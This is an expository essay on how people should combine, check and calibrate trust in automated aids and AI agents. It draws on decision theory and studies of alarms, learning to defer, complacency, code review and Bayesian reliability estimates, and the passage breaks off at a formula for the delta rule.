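Deciding case by case helps only if one party's evidence can sometimes overturn the other's verdict. Suppose missing a faulty part is ten times as bad as rejecting a sound one, so a part should be rejected when its odds of being faulty are higher than 1 to 10. Suppose also that the inspector is so tired that she wrongly flags 20% of sound parts instead of 10%. A part that only the machine flags now has odds of 1 to 8 and should be rejected, while a part that only she flags has odds of 1 to 18 and should be kept. The best rule is then to follow the machine on every part, since her yes-or-no verdict never changes the decision, though a glaring crack still should. The alert in the milk plant was a more extreme example, since the operator's suspicion could not outweigh it.

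Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best sensitivity a person can reach with a yes-or-no aid, assuming that the aid's threshold suits the pair:

| Person alone | Aid alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 |

Combining a person with an aid gives the largest gain over the better of the two when they are about equally sensitive, as in the parts factory. When their sensitivities differ by a factor of two, there is little to gain, and more to lose if the person gives the aid too much or too little weight. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), students acted as quality-control workers. With help from a machine with a sensitivity of 2.3, students with a sensitivity of 1 could at best match the machine. They reached about 2.0, so the machine would have done better alone.

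Zhou's luggage screeners fit the same pattern. With a two-level alarm, the sensitivity of screener and machine together exceeded the machine's alone by about 70% when the machine was 70% reliable, by 41% at 80% and by 11% at 90%. *Leaving money on the table* also found that people use the best aids least efficiently, so a manager with a very good machine has two reasons to stop asking for a second opinion on every case. But a person who has information the machine lacks may still be decisive in a few cases, even if her average performance is poor.

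### Setting the alarm for the pair

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that setting an alarm's threshold where the machine performs best alone, as is usual, is not best for the machine and its human monitor together. They modelled a person who analyses the data further when an alarm sounds, as in a cockpit or a power-plant control room, and found that the pair's performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the person's monitoring strategy.

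The parts factory illustrates the size of the effect. If a miss counts as five false alarms, the machine does best by itself when it flags 78% of faulty parts and 9% of sound ones. Its weighted error total is then 189, compared with 343 at a setting where it flags parts much more readily, catching 96% of faulty ones but also flagging 36% of sound ones. But if the factory combines the machine's verdicts with the inspector's usual ones in the best way, the total is 185 at the first setting and 148 at the second. The machine mostly duplicates the inspector's caution at the first setting, whereas at the second it clears more than half of the sound parts while missing hardly any faulty ones, and her verdicts remove most of the false alarms.

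The ranking reverses if the inspector shifts her threshold as the contingent criterion requires. The pair then costs 112 at the first setting and 129 at the second. A designer therefore needs to know how the operator will respond to the alarms before choosing the alarm's threshold.

These figures assume the inspector stays equally accurate however many alarms she gets. Sorkin and Woods argue that designers should also set the alarm according to the operator's workload, because an operator who must investigate each alarm has less time for the next. Wickens and Colcombe summarize Sorkin and Woods's result as showing that a person with an alarm may outperform a person without one only when false alarms are fairly rare. The jumpy setting would give the inspector 420 flags per 1,000 parts, compared with 160 at the cautious setting, so it makes sense only if she has time to examine them all properly.

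### Compliance with alarms, reliance on silence

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two ways an operator responds to an alarm system, *compliance* and *reliance*. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in this narrower sense, is carrying on with other work while it is silent. A single measure of how much the operator uses the system can hide a mistake in either.

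Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence should be judged separately, because an alarm and a silence are different pieces of evidence. One in ten parts in the factory is faulty. With the machine's original error rates, 33% of flagged parts are faulty, compared with 1.4% of unflagged parts. The inspector is therefore right to doubt any single flag and to give unflagged parts little attention. If the factory moves to the jumpy setting, the shares become 23% and 0.7%, so she should comply less with flags and rely more on their absence. People comply less after many false alarms, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. Up to a point, this is a correct inference from the alarm's record.

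Wickens and Colcombe observed this trade-off in student pilots who steered with a joystick while a 75% reliable alert warned of nearby aircraft. The alert produced as many misses as false alarms in one experiment and four false alarms for every miss in another. With more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alert less but identified conflicts more accurately. They also steered better, presumably because they could assume no aircraft was near when the alert was silent and keep their eyes on the main task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers are somewhat justified in accepting more false alarms, since misses also seem to harm the pilot's other work.

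### Sending each case to one party

Combining two verdicts requires both parties to examine the part. Computer scientists have mostly studied an arrangement that takes less work, in which a program decides which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. The rule "Reject only when both flag" can work this way. The machine clears the 730 parts it doesn't flag, and the inspector examines the other 270. The cost of errors is still 158, and she examines 73% fewer parts.

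The older form of this idea is *classification with a reject option*, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. The program may decline to answer, at a fixed penalty, and should do so whenever the expected penalty for a wrong answer is greater. In practice, as *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) explains, the program gives each answer a confidence score and withholds those that score below a threshold.

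This rule is weak because it takes only the program into account. *MPD$^2$-Router* (2026), a paper on glaucoma screening, argues that a clinic also needs to know whether the person who receives the case is likely to do better. Suppose the program has a 60% chance of reading a blurred image correctly and the doctor has a 50% chance. The rule sends the image to the doctor because the program's confidence is low, even though she is more likely to misread it. If the program is 95% likely to be right and the doctor 99%, the program keeps the case because its confidence is high, although the doctor would be more likely to get it right.

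*Learning to defer*, which David Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the two. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard rule for the case where all errors cost the same. For a case $x$ with true answer $y$, the program should defer when

$$P(\text{expert is right} \mid x) \;\geq\; \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the chance that the program's best answer is correct. When some errors are worse than others, or the expert's time must be paid for, the rule assigns the case to whichever party has the lower expected loss. The program learns this rule from past cases that include both the expert's answers and the true ones. One common method adds "defer" to the program's possible outputs, and training raises the score of "defer" on cases the expert got right.

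Researchers have usually tested such systems with simulated experts, so results with real ones are informative. According to *MPD$^2$-Router*, a 2023 system called CoDoC improved diagnostic accuracy and reduced workload in screening. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. The AI was right on 92.0% of judgements, the radiologists on 91.9%, and the radiologists with assistance on 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer, in which a program chooses between the AI and an unassisted radiologist, reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. When the program could also choose a radiologist with the AI's advice, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and radiologists handled only 38% of the judgements.

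That gain may not carry over to a hospital. Sun and colleagues pooled the radiologists' readings into one composite expert because no single radiologist had read enough of the images. The 97.5% is also the best result among many versions of the program. One of the best versions did not use the X-ray. Its only input was which of 14 conditions was in question, so it made one fixed choice for each condition about who should judge it. It is also odd that this information helped so much with three options and not at all with two. On two larger collections of X-rays, ordinary deferral beat both parties, raising accuracy from 91.0% to 95.0% on one and from 94.0% to 95.3% on the other, but the AI's answers there were simulated.

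A rule learned from past cases also assumes that the expert's performance stays the same, so a program trained on rested radiologists would keep sending them cases when they were tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses another published curve, in which radiologists' hit rate falls from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings.

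Mou and colleagues let the program track the expert's recent record and defer to her less when that record worsens. This beat ordinary learning to defer on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were simulated and their accuracy was made to drift. In use, the program can update the expert's record only with cases it has sent her and somebody has verified. If it stops sending her cases after a bad run, it gets no new evidence that she has recovered, so it may need to send her an occasional case even when its own answer seems more likely to be right.

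## How much checking is worth its cost?

An operator who delegates a task can often inspect the result before using it. In an earlier example, the engineer could see immediately and without effort whether her coding agent had failed. More often, somebody has to read the code, run it and consider what else it might break. Decision theorists treat that time as what the operator gives up to get information. The information is valuable only if it could change what she does next, and its value is the amount by which it reduces her expected loss.

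Suppose a report takes an analyst 60 minutes to write by hand. Delegating it to a machine takes her 5 minutes, and checking the result takes 15. Assume for now that her checks catch every failure, that they never reject good work, and that she rewrites by hand whatever fails. If the machine succeeds with probability $p$, her expected time in minutes is

$$5 + 15 + (1-p) \times 60$$

This is less than 60 when $p$ is above one third.

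She could also use the report unchecked. Let $L$ be the cost of an undetected failure, measured in minutes of her work. Her expected cost is then $5 + (1-p)L$, and checking is the better choice when

$$L > 60 + \frac{15}{1-p}$$

The formula includes 60 minutes because she still has to write the report when she catches a failure. The fraction is the checking time she spends per failure found. If the machine succeeds 90% of the time, she makes an average of ten 15-minute checks per failure, which takes 150 minutes, so checking is worthwhile only if an undetected failure is worse for her than losing 210 minutes. At 99%, the threshold is 1,560 minutes, or 26 hours.

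If an undetected failure costs ten hours, her expected costs in minutes are these:

| Machine's success rate | By hand | Delegate and check | Delegate without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60 | 62 | 425 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 50 | 305 |
| 0.90 | 60 | 26 | 65 |
| 0.99 | 60 | 21 | 11 |

She should write the report herself if the machine's success rate is below one third, check its work if the rate is between one third and about 0.97, and use its work unchecked if the rate is higher. If a failure loses her less than 60 minutes, she shouldn't check even if checking takes no time, because she would rather accept a bad report than write a new one.

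### When the check misses failures

Real checks are imperfect. If the analyst's check catches only a share $d$ of failures, delegating with a check costs

$$20 + (1-p)\,[\,60d + (1-d)L\,]$$

With perfect checks, $L$ drops out of this expression, so the harm a failure could do has no bearing on whether to delegate. With imperfect checks it matters again. If an undetected failure costs ten hours, delegating with a check beats working by hand only above these success rates:

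| Share of failures caught | Lowest success rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.88 |

An analyst who is bad at spotting the machine's mistakes should delegate less, and she should also check less of what she does delegate. The condition for checking becomes $L > 60 + 15/[d(1-p)]$, so with a 90% reliable machine and a check that catches half the failures, the loss from an undetected failure must exceed 360 minutes, instead of 210, to justify checking. False rejections raise this threshold further, because each one wastes an hour on rewriting a sound report.

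She can also choose how thoroughly to check. Suppose a 5-minute skim catches 60% of failures, and a further 10 minutes of careful reading catches another 30%. At a success rate of 0.90, if a failure still sets her back ten hours, the skim saves her an expected 32 minutes and the careful reading another 16, so both are worth doing. At 0.97 the skim saves about 10 minutes and the careful reading about 5, so she should only skim. At 0.99 the skim saves about 3 minutes, so she should do neither. Because the right amount of checking depends on the success rate, a manager can't tell whether she is careless just from seeing her skim.

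### What counts as complacency

The same reasoning applies to an operator who supervises a machine while doing other work. She must decide how often to look at it. Suppose each look costs $k$ minutes of other work, the machine fails on average $\lambda$ times a minute, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs $h$ minutes of work. If she looks every $T$ minutes, a failure goes unnoticed for $T/2$ minutes on average, and her cost per minute is

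$$\frac{k}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}$$

which is lowest when $T = \sqrt{2k/(\lambda h)}$. If a look takes six seconds, the machine fails once in 1,000 minutes, and each unnoticed minute costs two minutes of work, she should look every ten minutes. An experimenter who counts a failure as missed after five minutes would then find that she misses half of them, even though her monitoring is optimal.

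*Complacency* usually means monitoring a machine too little because one trusts it too much. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that calling an operator complacent requires comparing her monitoring with an optimal rate, and that a missed failure doesn't show that she looked less often than she should have. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's article *Complacency*, they add that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Even by their standard, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* checked too little on any plausible estimate of costs.

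The best-known evidence for complacency came from an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993. They had 24 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The participants had to step in when the system failed to correct one. The system's reliability stayed constant for half of the participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and alternated between those levels every ten minutes for the other half. Participants noticed about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it alternated. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed nearly all the failures.

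The 33% detection rate is low, but we can't tell from it whether the operators checked too rarely, because Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had not worked out how often a sensible person with two other tasks should have looked at the gauges. The gap between the groups is stronger evidence, because both had the same tasks. Still, operators whose automation keeps changing have more reason to check it than those whose automation behaves the same way for an hour. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Under those conditions, checking the automation also takes the most attention away from other work.

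In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard. They modelled the optimal pattern of looking in a flight simulation with one automated task, and assigned a cost to departures from it. When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But their efficiency rose over time, whereas complacency should have lowered it. The optimal pattern in this model was the same whatever the machine's reliability, while under the formula above, a machine that fails four times as often should be checked twice as often. Whether people are judged complacent can therefore depend on which costs the modeller includes.

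### Checking against a fixed norm

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology measured checking directly. Participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that reported and diagnosed faults. They had to click on a gauge to see its reading, which disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer could record what each person had looked at. The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis, and scored participants by the share of those readings they opened.

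Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found that 23 engineering students opened an average of 60% of the readings needed to check an automated aid's diagnoses. The aid's last diagnosis was false, and 74% of the students followed it. Four fifths of those who followed it had checked incompletely, while the rest had opened every reading they needed. On earlier faults, the students who later caught the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

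This is better evidence than a detection rate, because it shows that the people who missed the error had been checking less all along. But the standard is complete verification, which may be more checking than is worth the effort. By the time of the false diagnosis, the aid had diagnosed at least 19 faults for each student, all correctly, and the students also had two other tasks to do. Someone who checks half the readings under those conditions may be right to skim, like the analyst with a 97% reliable machine. However, the experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it, so those who checked less did at least neglect an instruction.

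People seem to adjust their checking to the kind of failure they have met, which is roughly what a rational supervisor would do. Half the students had seen the aid fail to report two faults during practice. When no alarm was showing, they looked at the system about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the others. Only 18% of them missed the first unreported fault in the test, compared with 80% of the others. They did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. An earlier experiment by the group found the reverse pattern after false diagnoses in training.

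They also check less when checking is harder. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 42 students one of three versions of a decision aid. The students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough to verify a diagnosis, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system. For the hardest faults, most students using the most automated version looked at the readings but tended to skip the interventions.

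Even this nearly complete checking was a weak safeguard. When the aid gave its one false diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it, and 11 of those had opened every reading they needed to recognize the error. They had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught it. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

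In the earlier formula, $d$ was about 0.57 for this fault. With a check that good, the analyst's machine would have to succeed at least 86% of the time if an undetected failure wastes ten hours. Still, relying on the aid was not a bad policy overall. Students with an aid diagnosed almost all the other faults correctly, compared with about 91% for students without one. Even in the block with the false diagnosis, aided students got about 6.6 of the seven faults right, and unaided students about 6.4. The aid also made diagnosis faster.

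### Making answers cheap to check

If people check less when checking takes longer, one remedy is to make it faster. Suppose the analyst's check takes 3 minutes instead of 15 and is just as good. Delegating with a check then saves time at any success rate above 13%, and checking a 99% reliable machine is worthwhile when an undetected failure would waste more than 6 hours, instead of 26.

Designers have often hoped that explanations would help. For example, an AI system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might display how much weight it gave to age and past convictions. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), such explanations rarely improve decisions because they describe how the system reached its answer, while the person needs to know whether the answer is right. The paper argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it makes the answer easy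 to verify.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Suppose a program reports that a route exists from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the program draws the route, the person can trace it with a finger and see whether it crosses a wall. In many computer science problems, finding a solution may likewise take exponentially long but checking one is quick. If the drawn route does cross a wall, the program's answer may still be right, because another route may exist. How much a drawn route helps also depends on the question. If the program reports which of three exits is nearest and draws only the route to that one, the person still has to find the routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest routes to all three would help, though they did not test this.

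The same kind of explanation can work for one task and fail for another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm the answer. If a program labels a film review positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader can't tell whether the reviewer went on to call the film terrible. A plausible explanation may then make a wrong answer more convincing. A silly explanation can also mislead, because the answer may still be right, and a person who rejects that answer has to start over.

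Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tests of explanations and recorded whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did so in all five tests where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. In the other 24, the pair did so in only three, and in those three it also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld could see the results when they judged the explanations, and it is easier to call an explanation verifiable after seeing that it worked.

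Experiments that vary the effort of checking avoid this problem. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five of them with 731 people for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The difficulty of the mazes, the difficulty of the explanations, and the pay for correct answers all affected how often people accepted wrong answers. On hard mazes, where a highlighted route saves the most work, explanations reduced over-reliance. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. This fits the Berlin results and makes over-reliance look less like a fixed bias. Mazes are unusually easy to check, though, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medicine or law.

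Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 people judge factual claims with the help of either a search engine or a language model's explanations (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2024). People who used the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they trusted the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Fluent explanations can therefore make checking faster but less likely to catch errors. When the model argued both for and against a claim, people were less prone to trust it too much, but they still did no better than with the search engine.

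### Reviewing work done by AI

*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI paper that tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, includes a calculation much like the analyst's. Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand, and experts needed about 109 minutes to review a result. A professional who delegates, reviews, and redoes whatever fails saves time once the model succeeds on more than about 27% of tasks. At a 50% success rate she saves 23% of her time, and at 90% she saves 63%. Even a perfect model could save her only 73% if she kept reviewing everything.

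She should therefore be more willing to stop reviewing as models improve. By the earlier formula, reviewing work from a 90% reliable model is worthwhile if an undetected failure does harm equivalent to more than 25 hours of work. For a 99% reliable model, the threshold is 188 hours, more than a month of full-time work. Some failures in law, medicine or engineering do far more harm than that, while many in routine office work do far less. These figures assume that the reviewer catches every failure, so the thresholds would be higher for real reviewers, who miss some.

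*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. The company reached the goal after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

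| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. The records don't show how carefully they read the code. Some of the Berlin students opened every reading and still missed the error, which is a reason not to assume that every approval was an effective check.

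The company may have been right to drop many of its reviews, because they would have found little. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures mostly capture failures that somebody notices soon and can easily reverse, for which $L$ is small. He and colleagues point out that the measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. A security hole that nobody finds for two years could cost the company more than it saved by skipping reviews.

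The company's reviewers were also short of time, unlike the analyst. When reviewers have more changes than they can review in a working day, reviewing one means skipping another and missing whatever that review would have caught. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go in without human review and keeping track of the code that nobody reads. Automated review costs little, so it can be worthwhile even if it catches few errors. It catches fewer still if the reviewing model tends to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

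A reviewer with one free hour and ten changes that each take 15 minutes to review should pick the four where a review prevents the most loss, which may not be the four most likely to be wrong. If a change to the payment system has a 5% chance of causing a failure that would lose 100 hours, the expected loss is five hours. The expected loss is only three minutes for a change to a help page with a 30% chance of a failure that would lose ten minutes.

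## How can the operator judge a reliability that is not known?

In practice, the operator has to estimate the success rates that the calculations so far have treated as known. She can use a record of past results, perhaps some published test scores, and the machine's stated confidence.

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The machine's *actual reliability* is the share of cases of a given kind that it would get right over the long run. The *supported estimate* is the chance of success that the operator's evidence justifies. Her *belief* is the chance she assigns. The software engineer from earlier gains by delegating a feature to her coding agent when its chance of success is above 0.70. Suppose the agent's actual rate is 0.60, but it has been lucky so far and her evidence supports 0.80. Delegating is then the right choice given her evidence, even though she loses by it on average. If she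 instead believes the rate is 0.65 because she dislikes the agent's coding style, and writes the feature herself, she does better on average, but her choice is wrong because her evidence supported delegating.

The operator's choice should be judged by the reliability estimate that the evidence supports. She can't act on an actual rate she can't know, and judging her by her own belief would excuse any choice, however careless the belief. The evidence should include what she could have obtained with almost no effort. Otherwise, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* would be excused simply because they didn't look. The operator's belief still helps explain what went wrong. If an engineer's belief doesn't fit the record, she needs to see the record. If it does fit and she still chooses badly, she has probably misjudged the costs.

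### Updating on a track record

The usual way to turn a record into an estimate is the *Beta-Binomial model*. It assumes that the machine succeeds on each case with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the other cases. The operator's uncertainty about $p$ takes the form of a Beta distribution, a curve proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. One can read $a$ and $b$ as the successes and failures that her prior knowledge is worth. If she then observes $s$ successes and $f$ failures, Bayes' rule multiplies the curve by $p^s(1-p)^f$, which gives another Beta curve with larger counts. The chance that the next case succeeds is the mean of that curve:

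$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+s+f}$$

Updating is therefore just counting. Suppose the engineer's prior knowledge is worth 8 successes and 2 failures, so she starts at 0.80. One failure lowers the estimate to 8/11, or 0.73. If she instead sees ten trials with three failures, it falls to 15/20, or 0.75. Both are above 0.70, so she should go on delegating. The same evidence would move other engineers by different amounts:

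| Prior successes and failures | Before | After one failure | After ten trials with three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Two operators can therefore see the same ten results, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether to delegate. An observer can't call either operator irrational without knowing what that operator knew beforehand. In most realistic cases, a single failure is weak evidence. With the middle prior, the estimate falls below the threshold only after two failures in a row, and with the strongest, only after fifteen.

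For a single task, a risk-neutral operator who trusts her prior needs only the mean of her estimate of the automation's reliability. If the mean is 0.75, the same choice is justified whether she has seen four cases or four thousand. The amount of evidence matters when she can learn from the result.

### When the average does not apply

The model assumes that all cases are alike, but they seldom are. Suppose the coding agent succeeds on 95% of routine features and 40% of changes to the database, and 80% of the engineer's work is routine. Its overall success rate is 84%, which is above her threshold, so she delegates everything. With the values used earlier (a feature is worth 100, minus 40 for the effort of writing it or 10 for delegating it), delegating everything is worth 74 per task, compared with 60 for writing everything herself. Delegating only the routine features is worth 80. If she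 moves to a team where 70% of the work involves the database, the agent's overall success rate drops to about 57%, although the agent has not changed.

She can avoid this by keeping a separate count for each kind of task, but each count then grows more slowly. If the categories are very fine, each holds only two or three cases, and her estimates stay close to her prior. To decide how finely to divide the record, she has to judge which differences between tasks affect the machine's reliability.

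A test score can also measure a different unit of work from the one the operator wants to delegate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they got credit only for succeeding consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a family.

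The figure an operator needs depends on the job. If she wants one answer, she needs the single-try rate. If any mistake in a batch of similar questions would ruin the job, she needs something like the lower figure, and the rate falls further for longer jobs. A machine that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time. An operator whose threshold for delegating is 0.90 should therefore delegate a single step but not the whole 20-step job.

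Even when such a score measures the right unit of work, it does not predict how reliable the system will be on the operator's own tasks. Kelly and colleagues built the question families from seed questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam leaves out the easy questions that all five always got right. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an operator who sends only text should expect fewer errors than the average suggests. Scores also go out of date. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models made significant progress on the exam in six months. When a supplier replaces the model behind a service, the old record comes from a different model. The operator can reasonably keep the old estimate but give it less weight, for instance by treating 80 successes and 20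 failures as 8 and 2.

### Trying a machine that falls below the threshold

The operator can often learn how reliable an agent is only by delegating tasks to it. Because each task provides some of this information as well as a result, delegating can be the right choice even when the result alone would not justify it.

Suppose she is considering a new agent, and what she knows about it is equivalent to having seen 2 successes and 1 failure. Her estimate is 0.67, slightly below the threshold. If she has only one feature to build, she should write it herself, which is worth 60, compared with 56.7 for delegating. If more features are coming, she can try the agent on the first one, which loses her 3.3 on average. If the agent succeeds, which has a two-thirds chance, her estimate rises to 0.75, and delegating the next feature is worth 5 more than writing it. If the agent fails, her estimate drops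 to 0.50 and she goes back to writing features herself. With two features to build, the expected loss and gain from the trial cancel out. With three she gains 5 on average by trying, and with five she gains about 16.

Decision theorists call this a *bandit problem*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and must divide her plays between the one that has paid best so far and others that might turn out better. Similarly, the engineer can write the feature herself, with known odds of success, or delegate it to one of several agents whose odds she doesn't know.

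A trial is worth more when she knows less. If her knowledge of the agent were equivalent to seeing 20 successes and 10 failures, her estimate would again be 0.67, but it would take four successes in a row to reach 0.70. With five features to build, a trial would not be worthwhile. This holds generally. If the operator discounts future rewards by a constant factor per period, the best policy is to compute a number for each option, called its *Gittins index* after the statistician John Gittins, and choose the option with the highest. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) cites a proof that, for success-or-failure tasks with a Beta prior, the index falls as the prior's weight rises if its mean stays the same. Exact values are hard to compute, as *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains, because there are infinitely many possible records.

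The Gittins index has a simple approximation for patient operators. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that, when rewards and beliefs are normally distributed, the index approaches the matching percentile of the operator's belief as the discount factor approaches 1. With a factor of 0.99, that is about the 99th percentile. An operator with many similar tasks ahead should therefore first judge an untried machine by the highest success rate it could plausibly have, then lower that figure as results come in.

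That advice is bad when failures do serious harm. If a failed feature would corrupt customers' records and do damage worth 900, the engineer's threshold is 0.97, and one trial of the new agent costs her about 303 instead of 3.3. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), which also treats repeated delegation as a bandit problem, warns that trial and error is less suitable the higher the stakes. But the engineer may be able to get the same information at a lower cost by having the agent rebuild some features she has already written and comparing the results. Each rebuild costs 10 plus the cost of the comparison, and it puts no records at risk.

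Learning only from delegated tasks also makes mistaken distrust last longer than mistaken trust. An overrated agent keeps getting tasks, and its failures correct the estimate, but an underrated agent gets no more tasks that could correct it. Suppose an agent with an actual success rate of 0.90 fails on its first two tasks, which happens one time in a hundred. An engineer who initially estimated its rate at 0.80 will lower her estimate to 0.67 and stop delegating. She will never find out that the agent was good unless she deliberately tries it again.

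### How people learn a machine's reliability

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people's learning with the Beta-Binomial model. In the study, 240 US adults each completed ten trials of each of three tasks (7,200 trials in all) with what appeared to be one AI assistant. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time at judging the grammar of sentences, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied between participants.

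On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They then estimated how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial. Because they saw both answers whether or not they had delegated, they had no reason to delegate just to learn how reliable the AI was.

Before each task, the researchers also asked the participant how reliable she would think the AI was if its next answer turned out right, and how reliable if it turned out wrong. The two replies show how much weight she gives to her prior. Someone who starts at 80 percent and expects to move to 82 percent after a success and 73 percent after a failure is reasoning as if she had already seen ten cases.

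Participants moved their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. The main analysis could use only 3,430 belief changes, because many replies made no sense as probabilities. It gave an estimate of 52%, and other ways of handling the unusable replies gave 47% to 49%. For the engineer, a failure that should lower her estimate from 0.80 to 0.73 would lower it only to about 0.76. The true shortfall may be smaller, because the Bayesian standard depends on each person's replies to hypothetical questions, and noise in those replies biases the 52% figure downwards.

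Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. When a participant ended a task with a belief 10 points higher, she began the next about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict. The participants had reason to think they were dealing with one system, and a system that is poor at grammar may well be poor at other things. How much to carry over depends on how closely a machine's abilities are correlated, which the participants could not know. Carrying beliefs over was misleading in this experiment because the system was less reliable on any task that followed the 90% one.

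Each additional point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation went with an initial belief about the AI's reliability that was about 8 points higher. A belief 10 points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and self-confidence 10 points higher lowered them by about 14%. Both effects are in the right direction but gradual, whereas someone who wanted only to maximise correct answers would switch abruptly when her belief about the AI passed her confidence in herself.

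An earlier project with longer sequences found what seems to be the opposite error. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with help from an automated adviser. After each ship, the students learned whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that the next piece of advice would be right. The adviser's reliability usually changed without warning during the session, in one condition from 90% to 30% and back.

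Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models of learning to each student's estimates. A Beta-Binomial model like the engineer's did badly, and was the best fit for at most 9% of the clearly classified students in any condition. Students reacted much more strongly to the latest result than it allows. The best model overall, in seven of eight conditions, was a version of the *delta rule*, under which the new estimate $r_t$ is

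$$r_t = r_{t-1} + \alpha\,(x_t - r_{t-1})$$

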